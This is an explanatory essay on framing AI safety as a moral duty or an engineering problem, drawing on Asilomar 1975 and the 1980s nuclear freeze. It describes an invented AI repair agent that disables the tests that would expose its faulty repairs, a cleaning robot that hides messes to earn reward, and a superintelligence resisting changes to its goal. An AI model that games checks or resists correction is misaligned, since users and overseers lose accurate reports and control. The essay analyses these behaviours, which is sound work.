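# Framing AI safety as a moral duty or as an engineering problem: costs and benefits

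## What the two framings say

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. It covers problems ranging from ordinary malfunctions to the possibility that a very capable system escapes human control. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. People in the field who agree on a danger may describe it as a wrong that people have a duty to prevent or as a fault that skilled people can find and fix.

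In an invented case, a company trains an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to repair software. Although nobody at the company wants it to, the agent learns to switch off the tests that would expose its bad repairs, and it keeps doing so for customers who don't know about it.

Two different accounts of the same event can both be true. A critic could say that the company knew it did not understand its own product, sold it anyway because a rival was about to, and left strangers to bear the risk. An engineer on the team could say that training rewarded the agent whenever no test failed, and since a test that never ran could not fail, the agent learned to switch tests off.

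| | As a moral duty | As an engineering problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company put speed ahead of other people's safety | The reward was a poor stand-in for working software |
| Who must act | Executives, regulators, citizens who can press them | People with the skill to change the training |
| Remedy | Withdraw the agent, compensate customers, punish repeat offences | A better reward, a monitor, tighter limits on what the agent can touch |
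| Proof of success | Nobody bears a risk that the company had no right to impose | The behaviour falls below a stated rate in tests that look for it |

The last row causes the most trouble. An engineer can report that the agent used to disable tests in one run out of fifty, now does so in one out of ten thousand, and call that progress. Someone who thinks the company had no right to expose its customers to any risk would see the same report as an admission of wrongdoing. The moral framing can fail too, because a company can sign every pledge its critics draft and still ship the faulty agent if nobody measures its behavior.

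### Frames and audiences

A frame presents an issue as being about one thing rather than another, which suggests its cause, who must act and what counts as a solution. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four elements. The engineer's account of the repair agent contains no moral judgement, and Entman held that what a text omits can matter as much as what it includes.

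Moral framing, which the critic uses, presents a risk as a question of right and wrong, with duties, wrongdoers and victims. Engineering framing presents it as a technical problem that people measure, reduce and check with tests.

Wording alone can change choices a great deal. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it. Only 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 would die. The parallel with AI is loose, because the two descriptions of the programme were arithmetically the same, while the critic and the engineer pick out different facts. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested descriptions of AI itself in *Siri, Show Me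 Scary Images of AI* and found only a small gap in support for AI between Americans who read a hopeful sentence about it and those who read an ominous one.

A speaker chooses the framing but not the attitude the audience ends up with. A moralised attitude, or moral conviction, is a view that a person holds as a matter of right and wrong, not as a preference or a calculation. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-authors distinguish it from a preference, which people readily tolerate in others, and from a convention, such as driving on the right, which Americans insist on at home but think unnecessary in Britain. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) says that no issue is moral in itself, and that researchers can identify a moral conviction by asking people how far a view reflects their core moral beliefs. Someone who supports a smoking ban because smokers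 wrong the people around them holds a moralised attitude, while a neighbour who supports it because smoke smells does not.

Moral conviction helps with campaigning but makes negotiation harder. Skitka and colleagues report that people with stronger moral convictions on an issue are more politically active over it and rely less on authorities and peers, but are also less tolerant of those who disagree and less willing to compromise. They open with the example of Greta Thunberg, who began a school strike over the climate alone in 2018 and explained it as her moral responsibility. In March 2019, an estimated 1.6 million students in 124 countries walked out. Much of the evidence compares people who already differ in conviction, so it does not show that a moral message would create conviction. The most extreme form is absolute opposition, which people say they would maintain whatever the risks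 and benefits. For example, someone might reject genetically modified food and say that no proof of its safety could matter.

Strong values of this kind also make people think it wrong even to compare some things, such as lives and money. Such comparisons are called taboo trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for equipment and salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose to save the boy and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. In the other versions, he had one liver and two sick boys, and readers judged him more kindly when he thought for a long time.

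This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which means choosing measures by comparing their costs with the money value of what they save. A road authority does this when it compares the price of a crash barrier with the value of the lives the barrier would save. A team that weighs a month of safety testing against a month of lost sales sees the comparison as routine, but the public may find it shameful. However, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reported that people often go along with such a comparison once someone redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice like the one between the two boys.

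An advocate who expects resistance may try moral reframing, which is arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) gives the example of defending same-sex marriage to American conservatives by appealing to the patriotism of gay Americans instead of their equal rights. Advocates also face do-gooder derogation, in which people put down those who act on moral grounds because they expect to be judged by them. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011), a study of how meat eaters react to vegetarians, 47 percent of participants came up with negative words for vegetarians.

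Moral hazard is the worry that protection against a danger will weaken the effort to remove its cause. Despite its name, it is a claim about incentives, and an engineer can raise it as easily as a moralist. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, list seat belts among their examples, since a driver who feels safer may take more risks. According to *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, the term is strictly a misnomer where one remedy simply crowds out another, though the crowding out is real. In AI, the worry would be that a company with a good monitor for misbehaving agents stops trying to build agents that behave well.

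### Early writing on AI safety

Writers on AI mixed the two framings long before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) has a title about ethics, but its core argument concerns design. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. He argued that a superintelligence would work towards whatever top goal its designers had given it and might resist any change to that goal, so they had to get it right beforehand. His website now describes the paper as a case for solving what people today call the alignment problem.

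Bostrom saw two ways to fail, only the first of which has a culprit. The creators might build the system to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake and end up with a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories. He weighed the risks of superintelligence against the risks it could reduce. It could help protect humanity from other new technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of warring states, so the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible." A simple duty to prevent the danger from arising would rule out that advice.

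Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued for the engineering framing in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, which called for a new science of safe design. In a longer version, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) complained that most papers on machine ethics contained little more than debate over which school of ethics to install in machines. They argued that rules would not constrain a system smarter than its makers, because it could find ways around them. They wanted systems whose goals stay safe through thousands of rounds of self-improvement, preferably with a mathematical proof. As a stopgap, they discussed confinement, in which people ask a sealed-off system only questions with fixed answers that humans could check, such as which of two candidate cancer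 cures to test first.

Machine ethics meant giving moral rules to machines, so that subtitle does not reject moral argument in general. Yampolskiy and Fox judged the conduct of human researchers severely, and titled one section "Unconstrained AI Research is Unethical". They considered research on software that sorts mail or checks spelling ethical, but research into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level or above, unethical without careful safety design in advance. They proposed boards like those that review medical experiments, which would judge each project and restrict the dangerous ones through supervision, funding limits, or a partial or complete ban.

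The authors of the best-known technical agenda of the period picked their framing on purpose. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents. They thought that this could lead to needless speculation, and that it was usually most productive to frame the risk in terms of practical issues with current machine learning. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

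- it knocks over a vase because that is the faster route (side effects);
- it covers up messes, or disables its own vision, because it earns reward for seeing none (reward hacking);
- it has to tell a stray cellphone from a stray candy wrapper without asking the owner every time (scalable oversight);
- it tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration);
- it carries its office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

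Nobody in these stories does wrong, and each problem comes with proposed experiments, which made the subject easy for working engineers to take up. But this approach also left things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real uses of AI and looked for what the accident categories miss. Amodei and colleagues had sorted failures by where the technical design process went wrong, so their categories don't record who decided to deploy a system or who might have objected. Their vocabulary is still in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, relies on the 2016 distinctions and uses "accidental" to mean only that nobody intended the harm. In this sense, a system can do its assigned task very well and still accidentally bring about what its designers were trying to avoid.

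### A duty to do the engineering well

The two framings are compatible, and Yampolskiy and Fox use both. A person can believe that the makers of the repair agent have a duty to their customers and should meet it through better engineering. Bridge designers already have the same kind of duty under engineers' codes of ethics.

One step in the engineering also requires a moral judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses $\Pi$ for the policies, or ways of behaving, available to a system and $\Pi_H \subseteq \Pi$ for those acceptable under stated human and safety criteria. The technical question is whether a system that optimises its specified target can end up with a policy outside $\Pi_H$. Tests can help answer that question once someone has decided what belongs in $\Pi_H$, but testing cannot settle what belongs there.

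How well the two framings combine depends on the duty. Failure rates, thresholds and budgets fit a duty to take proper care, but not a duty never to impose the risk. Yampolskiy and Fox were near the strict end. They wanted proof of safety, admitted that nobody could yet prove that a self-improving system would keep its goals, and called it unethical to go ahead without careful safety design. Until there is proof, their position comes close to a ban.

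Arguments about framing often conflate the claims that AI safety is a duty, that saying so persuades people, and that researchers ought to say so. Whether there is a duty is an ethical question that opinion polls can't help answer. Experiments can test whether talk of duty persuades, though the results may differ between audiences. Feinberg and Willer warn that a moral appeal that moves one group can strengthen another's opposition. Those answers alone don't settle what researchers should say. A researcher might believe in the duty and expect talk of it to persuade, yet keep quiet for fear of losing colleagues whose help the work needs. Another might find such talk effective without believing in the duty. People do notice the difference between what works and what they can honestly say. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, a study of 249 American liberals, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla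 traced support for moral reframing to the belief that it works and opposition to worries about integrity.

### Four questions for every case

Much of the evidence on the effects of each framing outside the laboratory comes from disputes over dangerous technologies, from gene splicing in the 1970s to AI today. Because these disputes are not experiments, and campaigns, accidents and elections overlap, a safety measure that follows a moral campaign may have little to do with it. Asking the same four questions of each dispute at least makes the cases comparable.

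- Whom did the framing mobilise? Marchers count, and so do the specialists who gave years to a technical problem because someone had described it as one they could solve.
- Who dismissed it, and how? Opponents may call a campaigner self-righteous, an engineer complacent or a scenario speculative, and these charges call for different replies.
- Which safety measures did anyone pay for? A declaration is cheap, so the things to look for are budgets, staff, equipment and rules with inspectors behind them.
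- What did it cost or gain the experts who used it? The stakes for them include jobs, grants, access to decision-makers and their standing among colleagues, and the bill may arrive years after the speech.

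## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978: a risk kept technical

Biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, and those doing the work were the first to warn of the risks. They cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, joined it to a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry) and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA every time it divided. The technique let researchers make many copies of almost any gene, but nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying, say, a tumour virus gene could spread.

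In 1972, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. The next step would have been to put the product into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the AI safety group MIRI, reports that another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected, and that Berg dropped the experiment after talking it over with colleagues and friends. A year later, a much easier method let biologists combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard about it at a 1973 conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

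### The pause and the meeting

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

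The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work. They appealed to their colleagues' consciences by asking them to give up experiments, and they bound themselves as well. But they accused nobody, and the pause was to last only until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause.

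About 150 people attended the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* being one of five non-scientists invited. The organisers put new science on the programme as well as hazards, partly because they thought a meeting about risk alone would bore people. Until the end, they did not expect the participants to agree. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen voted against the final document, although they had signed the 1974 letter. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg also voted against it.

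The majority wanted to resume work under safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They thought protection should start high and change as knowledge improved. They conceded that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive".

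### How the containment worked

An NIH advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and spent more than a year turning the principle into rules. NIH released the rules on 23 June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. In *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, NIH acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

The rules combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment, meaning the room and its equipment, came in four levels, which Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes:

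- P1 is the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 adds safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 keeps air flowing inward, so that the whole laboratory works like a giant hood.
- P4 confines every experiment to airtight cabinets, where scientists work through glove ports, with further barriers around them.

Biological containment, which Talbot counts as a major advance from Asilomar, meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. Most researchers worked with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. K-12 with approved plasmids counted as the lowest level, EK1. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids further, for instance by making the bacteria need nutrients that are scarce in nature, or die in sunlight or bile. Laboratory tests then had to show that a marker gene on the plasmid survived outside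 special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times. EK3 required confirmation in animals, including humans or other primates.

Each experiment got a level of both kinds, depending mainly on where the DNA came from. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers splice in an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA. Some of them were:

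| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4 | EK2 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in people and primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect people. The rules allowed trade-offs between the barriers. Researchers could work with primate DNA in a P3 laboratory if the bacteria met EK3, although as of January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. A researcher who had purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99 percent and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes could drop one step on either scale.

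NIH banned some work, such as splicing genes for botulinum toxin or releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. It framed the risk almost purely as an engineering problem, estimating each hazard, matching it with a barrier and setting a numerical test for the crippled strains. However, the estimates were much less certain than the neat grid made them look.

### Why the rules got looser

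In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH published revised drafts, mailed one to more than 2,500 people, held a public hearing, and issued new guidelines in December 1978. These lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some entirely. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, usually to loosen them.

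The hazards that worried the biologists seem to have been almost non-existent. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. According to Grace, biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, and that the crippled bacteria were hardier than their makers had believed. The good safety record is therefore weak evidence that the containment would have stopped a dangerous organism. Containment did improve general laboratory safety, which had slipped as people with no training in handling microbes rushed into the field.

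The biologists had tied their restrictions to an estimate of risk, so the restrictions could be relaxed when the estimate fell. A lower estimate would not have been a reason to lift a ban based on the view that splicing genes is wrong. But the evidence for relaxing the restrictions in 1978 was largely expert judgement about one strain of bacteria, and NIH did not issue its formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979.

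### What the organisers set aside

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept some subjects off the agenda, including biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Many people then thought the Biological Weapons Convention, an international ban, had largely dealt with weapons. One working group warned against military uses anyway and recommended banning them by treaty.

Commercial use was already a realistic prospect. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the 1974 letter, applied for a patent on the technique that same year. The Asilomar statement said that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later, and it classed experiments with more than ten litres of culture as too dangerous for now if their products could do harm. But it discussed industrial use only in terms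 of scale and did not address who would own the technique or profit from it.

Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained the same year that the meeting had given "no explicit consideration" to the broader social or ethical implications, in a passage reprinted by Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site. The historian Charles Weiner later said the focus was "on the means, not the ends". Yet the narrow agenda may also be why the meeting worked. A commentary excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that it succeeded only because the organisers limited the questions to safety. Molecular biologists could settle in a few days which safety cabinet to use for bird DNA, but they had no special competence on whether anyone should redesign human beings, and probably would not have agreed.

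### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. *Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's film of the hearing, records him telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople. Cambridge Day quotes him warning of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein."

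After a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. The council also wanted a review board. James Sullivan, the Cambridge City Manager (1976), rejected a panel of advocates from both sides because each would try to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed and he saw a problem in letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He appointed residents instead, among them a former mayor with a heating oil business, a nurse, a structural engineer and a nun who worked at a hospital. The board also included physicians, one of them certified in infectious diseases, but Talbot notes that no member knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

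The residents had reopened the question of who gets to decide, which Asilomar had settled by its choice of guests. They also argued about who should monitor the laboratories and whether the universities should pay for it. The purposes of the research got less attention. Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, so even the citizens' inquiry was limited to safety.

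After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The city required the universities to include laboratory technicians on their biohazard committees and to give workers specific safety training. The council adopted the rules in February, about seven months after the moratorium began. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for the ordinance, making the vote unanimous. People without scientific training had understood the containment scheme well enough to tighten it, which counts against the view that such questions must stay with experts.

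### Did self-regulation keep stricter law away?

Berg later called Asilomar a success that let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health." Much evidence supports him. The guidelines came less than two years after the letter, no new agency was needed, and companies that the rules did not bind mostly followed them. The episode does not seem to have hurt its leaders either. Berg thought their openness had earned scientists public trust, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

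Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, quote Berg's phrase as a symptom of what went wrong. In their view, the scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best, and everyone else had to defer to them. They cite Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." They trace part of the long fight over genetically modified crops to the questions that Asilomar had excluded. That is plausible but hard to test, because the crops also raised disputes over trade and corporate power that a broader meeting in 1975 might not have settled. They have stronger evidence from the years just after Asilomar, when criticism and the threat of legislation forced NIH to open up its all-scientist advisory committee. NIH added two lay members in 1976, and in 1978 it enlarged the committee to 25, with at least six from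 fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment.

Congress tried to regulate recombinant DNA research despite the NIH guidelines, though many biologists had hoped self-regulation would keep it away and both camps tend to accept that it did. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified. A committee of federal agencies had recommended a law to extend the NIH rules to private industry. None of the bills reached the floor of either house, which Talbot attributes to great disagreement over their provisions. The reassuring Falmouth workshop also took place that summer, so fading fear may have mattered as much as the scientists' good conduct.

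Self-regulation didn't prevent local and state laws. Besides Cambridge, five towns and cities, including Princeton and Berkeley, made the NIH guidelines mandatory, and New York State and Maryland passed their own laws. In most of these places, the content of the law came from the scientists' rules. The record fits the claim that respected guidelines prevented national legislation less well than the more modest claim that they made it seem less urgent.

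### Asilomar as a model for AI

Grace studied whether Asilomar was a fair precedent for work on AI risk. She found that recombinant DNA and AI both posed dangers that were novel, hard to reason about and potentially too harmful to learn about by trial and error. But the biologists were dealing with experiments they already planned to do, and eminent scientists led the effort, while in 2015 AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others to the same conference centre. Their 23 Asilomar AI Principles covered much of what the biologists had left out, including ethics, an arms race in autonomous weapons and superintelligence. One principle was that developers should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety standards, but the document contained no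 standards and nothing like P1 to P4 for a funder to enforce.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 was similarly broad. About 300 people from 25 countries discussed biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Luis Campos, a historian and one of the organisers, told them that people remember 1975 in competing ways, as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elite's attempt to escape oversight. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) sharply contrasts the two meetings. In 1975, the scientists committed themselves to restraint, and NIH could turn that commitment into rules, whereas the entreaties ask others to act and so give regulators no such commitment to work from.

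The participants also could not have controlled their field as the biologists of 1975 did. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did such work then, while the tools are now cheap and widespread. One of the entreaties proposed access levels for AI models in biology, copied from laboratory biosafety levels, but with the warning that levels alone would be insufficient. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a case that shows why. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, had left out the sequences of viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

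## Nuclear weapons in the 1980s: a moral campaign and a technical reply

The biologists of 1975 raised an alarm and worked out the remedy themselves. Five years later, specialists also began the American campaign against the nuclear arms race, but they took their proposal to town meetings and churches, where it became a moral argument.

The dispute was over deterrence, the policy of preventing a nuclear attack by threatening to answer it with another. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Officials discussed deterrence mostly in terms of missile numbers and accuracy, a debate few voters followed. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

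### The freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. Several groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. In December 1979, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she persuaded them to ask both superpowers to stop together, arguing that most Americans would support this. In April 1980, her institute and three peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because the two arsenals were roughly equal, neither side would lose by stopping, and cuts could follow.

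People could understand the idea without knowing anything about warheads, and Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) puts the campaign's success down to that simplicity. The organisers also worked to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. Wittner gives the results:

- In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze supported it.
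- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did the same.
- On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country up to then. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures.
- That autumn, voters in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, about a third of the national electorate, had a freeze on their ballots. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places.

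Five polls in 1983 found average support for a freeze of 72 percent, with 20 percent opposed, almost the same as in 1982. Some of that support was shallow. The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, cites a *Newsweek* poll from the spring of 1982 in which 60 percent favoured a freeze but 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. In California, Reagan's home state, the freeze measure passed by only 52 percent to 48 after supporters had spent about $2 million on advertisements.

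In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. It was not binding, and it left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to freeze. The following week, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. Maar concludes that many members of Congress liked the idea of a freeze but were not committed to it. Voting for the resolution had no downside for them, and it pleased nearly three-quarters of the public.

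The White House took the campaign more seriously than Congress did. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many officials saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence plans. In an April 1982 memo, the aide Red Cavaney warned that the moral side of the issue would bring in activist clergy and churchgoers. He advised against mocking supporters, since their beliefs might be "strongly rooted in the morals of the argument". Memos like his are better evidence that the moral framing mobilised people than campaigners' own accounts, because the aides who wrote them wanted to stop the campaign.

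Reagan did not always follow the advice. In October 1982, he told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest people who wanted peace. The next month, he said foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, and cited two *Reader's Digest* articles. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed the campaign. Jerry Falwell, a television preacher who led the conservative Moral Majority, called supporters "freezeniks" in newspaper advertisements, and the military magazine article *More Harm Than Good* called them "misguided souls". Most of these attacks presented ordinary supporters as naive rather than wicked, which let politicians insult the campaign without insulting the 72 percent of voters who supported it. The attacks did not work well even among Falwell's own public, since a Gallup poll found that evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by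 more than three to one.

The campaign does not seem to have harmed the specialists who joined it. Roger Molander had worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under three presidents before he founded Ground Zero, which organised a week of talks and vigils in 650 communities in April 1982. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's successor, later appointed Forsberg as a consultant on nuclear policy.

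### What the Catholic bishops asked

The churches made the moral case most fully. The American Catholic bishops spent nearly two years on a pastoral letter about nuclear weapons. They approved it by 238 votes to 9 on 3 May 1983, the same week as the House vote, according to the official summary from the United States Catholic Conference (1983). A papal encyclical would make a similar religious intervention in the technical dispute over AI in 2026.

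In the letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the bishops said their contribution would not be "primarily technical or political". They started from Catholic just war doctrine, which allows nations to defend themselves but forbids them to kill civilians indiscriminately. As Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* reported, they held that no end could justify the killing that a nuclear war would inevitably cause, and they doubted that such a war could stay limited. They also condemned the arms race as an act of aggression against the poor, whose needs it left unmet.

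The bishops accepted deterrence for the time being, on the strict condition that governments treat it as a step towards disarmament. This compromise between a ban and the existing policy shaped what they asked of people who worked on weapons. They asked Catholics at every level of the defence industry to judge their own work by the letter's principles, rather than telling them to resign, and accepted that people might come to different conclusions. They wanted Catholics to support those who left on grounds of conscience, and the Church to guide those who stayed.

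Some bishops went much further. Raymond Hunthausen, the archbishop of Seattle, refused to pay half his income tax in protest at military spending and called a missile submarine based near his city "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound". Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* noted that this exposed him to federal indictment. An engineer who heard the archbishop would have had trouble staying in the job with a clear conscience, but the letter let engineers stay and keep thinking about it. The letter's milder demand was easier to accept, but it was also hard to say whether anyone had failed to meet it.

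Critics attacked the bishops' competence more than their principles. In Crisis Magazine's *Dear Archbishop Bernadin*, Catholic members of Congress thanked the bishops for spiritual guidance and told them that laymen were responsible for "the concrete application of moral principles". The conservative writer Dinesh D'Souza suggested that the bishops would fail an elementary test on nuclear strategy. Maar found an anonymous memo from December 1982 that urged the administration to raise abortion, a moral issue on which the bishops and Reagan agreed, because the bishops were divided over which issue should come first. It warned that Reagan would otherwise lose more Catholic votes in 1984. In public, administration officials stayed polite and claimed that they disagreed with nothing in the letter.

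### Reagan's moral answer

The administration had decided early that it could not leave the moral argument to its opponents. A Catholic official at the Education Department, Thomas Patrick Melady, advised in April 1982 that it should "prove that our position is the moral one". Reagan tried to do so in his "evil empire" speech to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida, on 8 March 1983. He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires", and argued that a freeze now would leave the Soviets no reason to negotiate. The bishops saw the threat to kill civilians as the great wrong, but Reagan told the evangelicals that the wrongdoer was the Soviet Union. In that view, American weapons were part of the defence against evil.

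Two weeks later, on 23 March, Reagan took up the bishops' complaint himself. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he told a television audience that relying on the threat of retaliation was "a sad commentary on the human condition" and asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" He then called on the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to find a way of making them "impotent and obsolete".

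This was moral reframing on a national scale, since Reagan defended a military programme by appealing to the values of the people campaigning against his military policy. He described the problem in moral terms but proposed an engineering solution. Freeze campaigners had wanted governments to stop building nuclear weapons. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, instead relied on laboratories to invent a defence against them, and nobody had to give up a weapon in the meantime.

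The engineering was very hard. Planners wanted several layers of defence, to hit missiles as they climbed and as they released their warheads, and to hit the warheads as they coasted through space and as they fell towards their targets. An American Physical Society panel studied the lasers and particle beams that might do some of this, and reported in 1987 that most of the crucial parts needed to improve by several orders of magnitude. Even in the best case, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to find out whether such weapons could work.

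Officials also disagreed about the purpose of missile defence. Some described a shield over the whole population, which would replace deterrence. Others wanted a partial defence that would protect American missiles and make a Soviet first strike harder to plan, which would strengthen deterrence. Reagan's question about saving lives fits the first aim much better, although the second was closer to what engineers might build.

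### What Congress paid

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists what each president requested and what Congress provided. The figures are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Each US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
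| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

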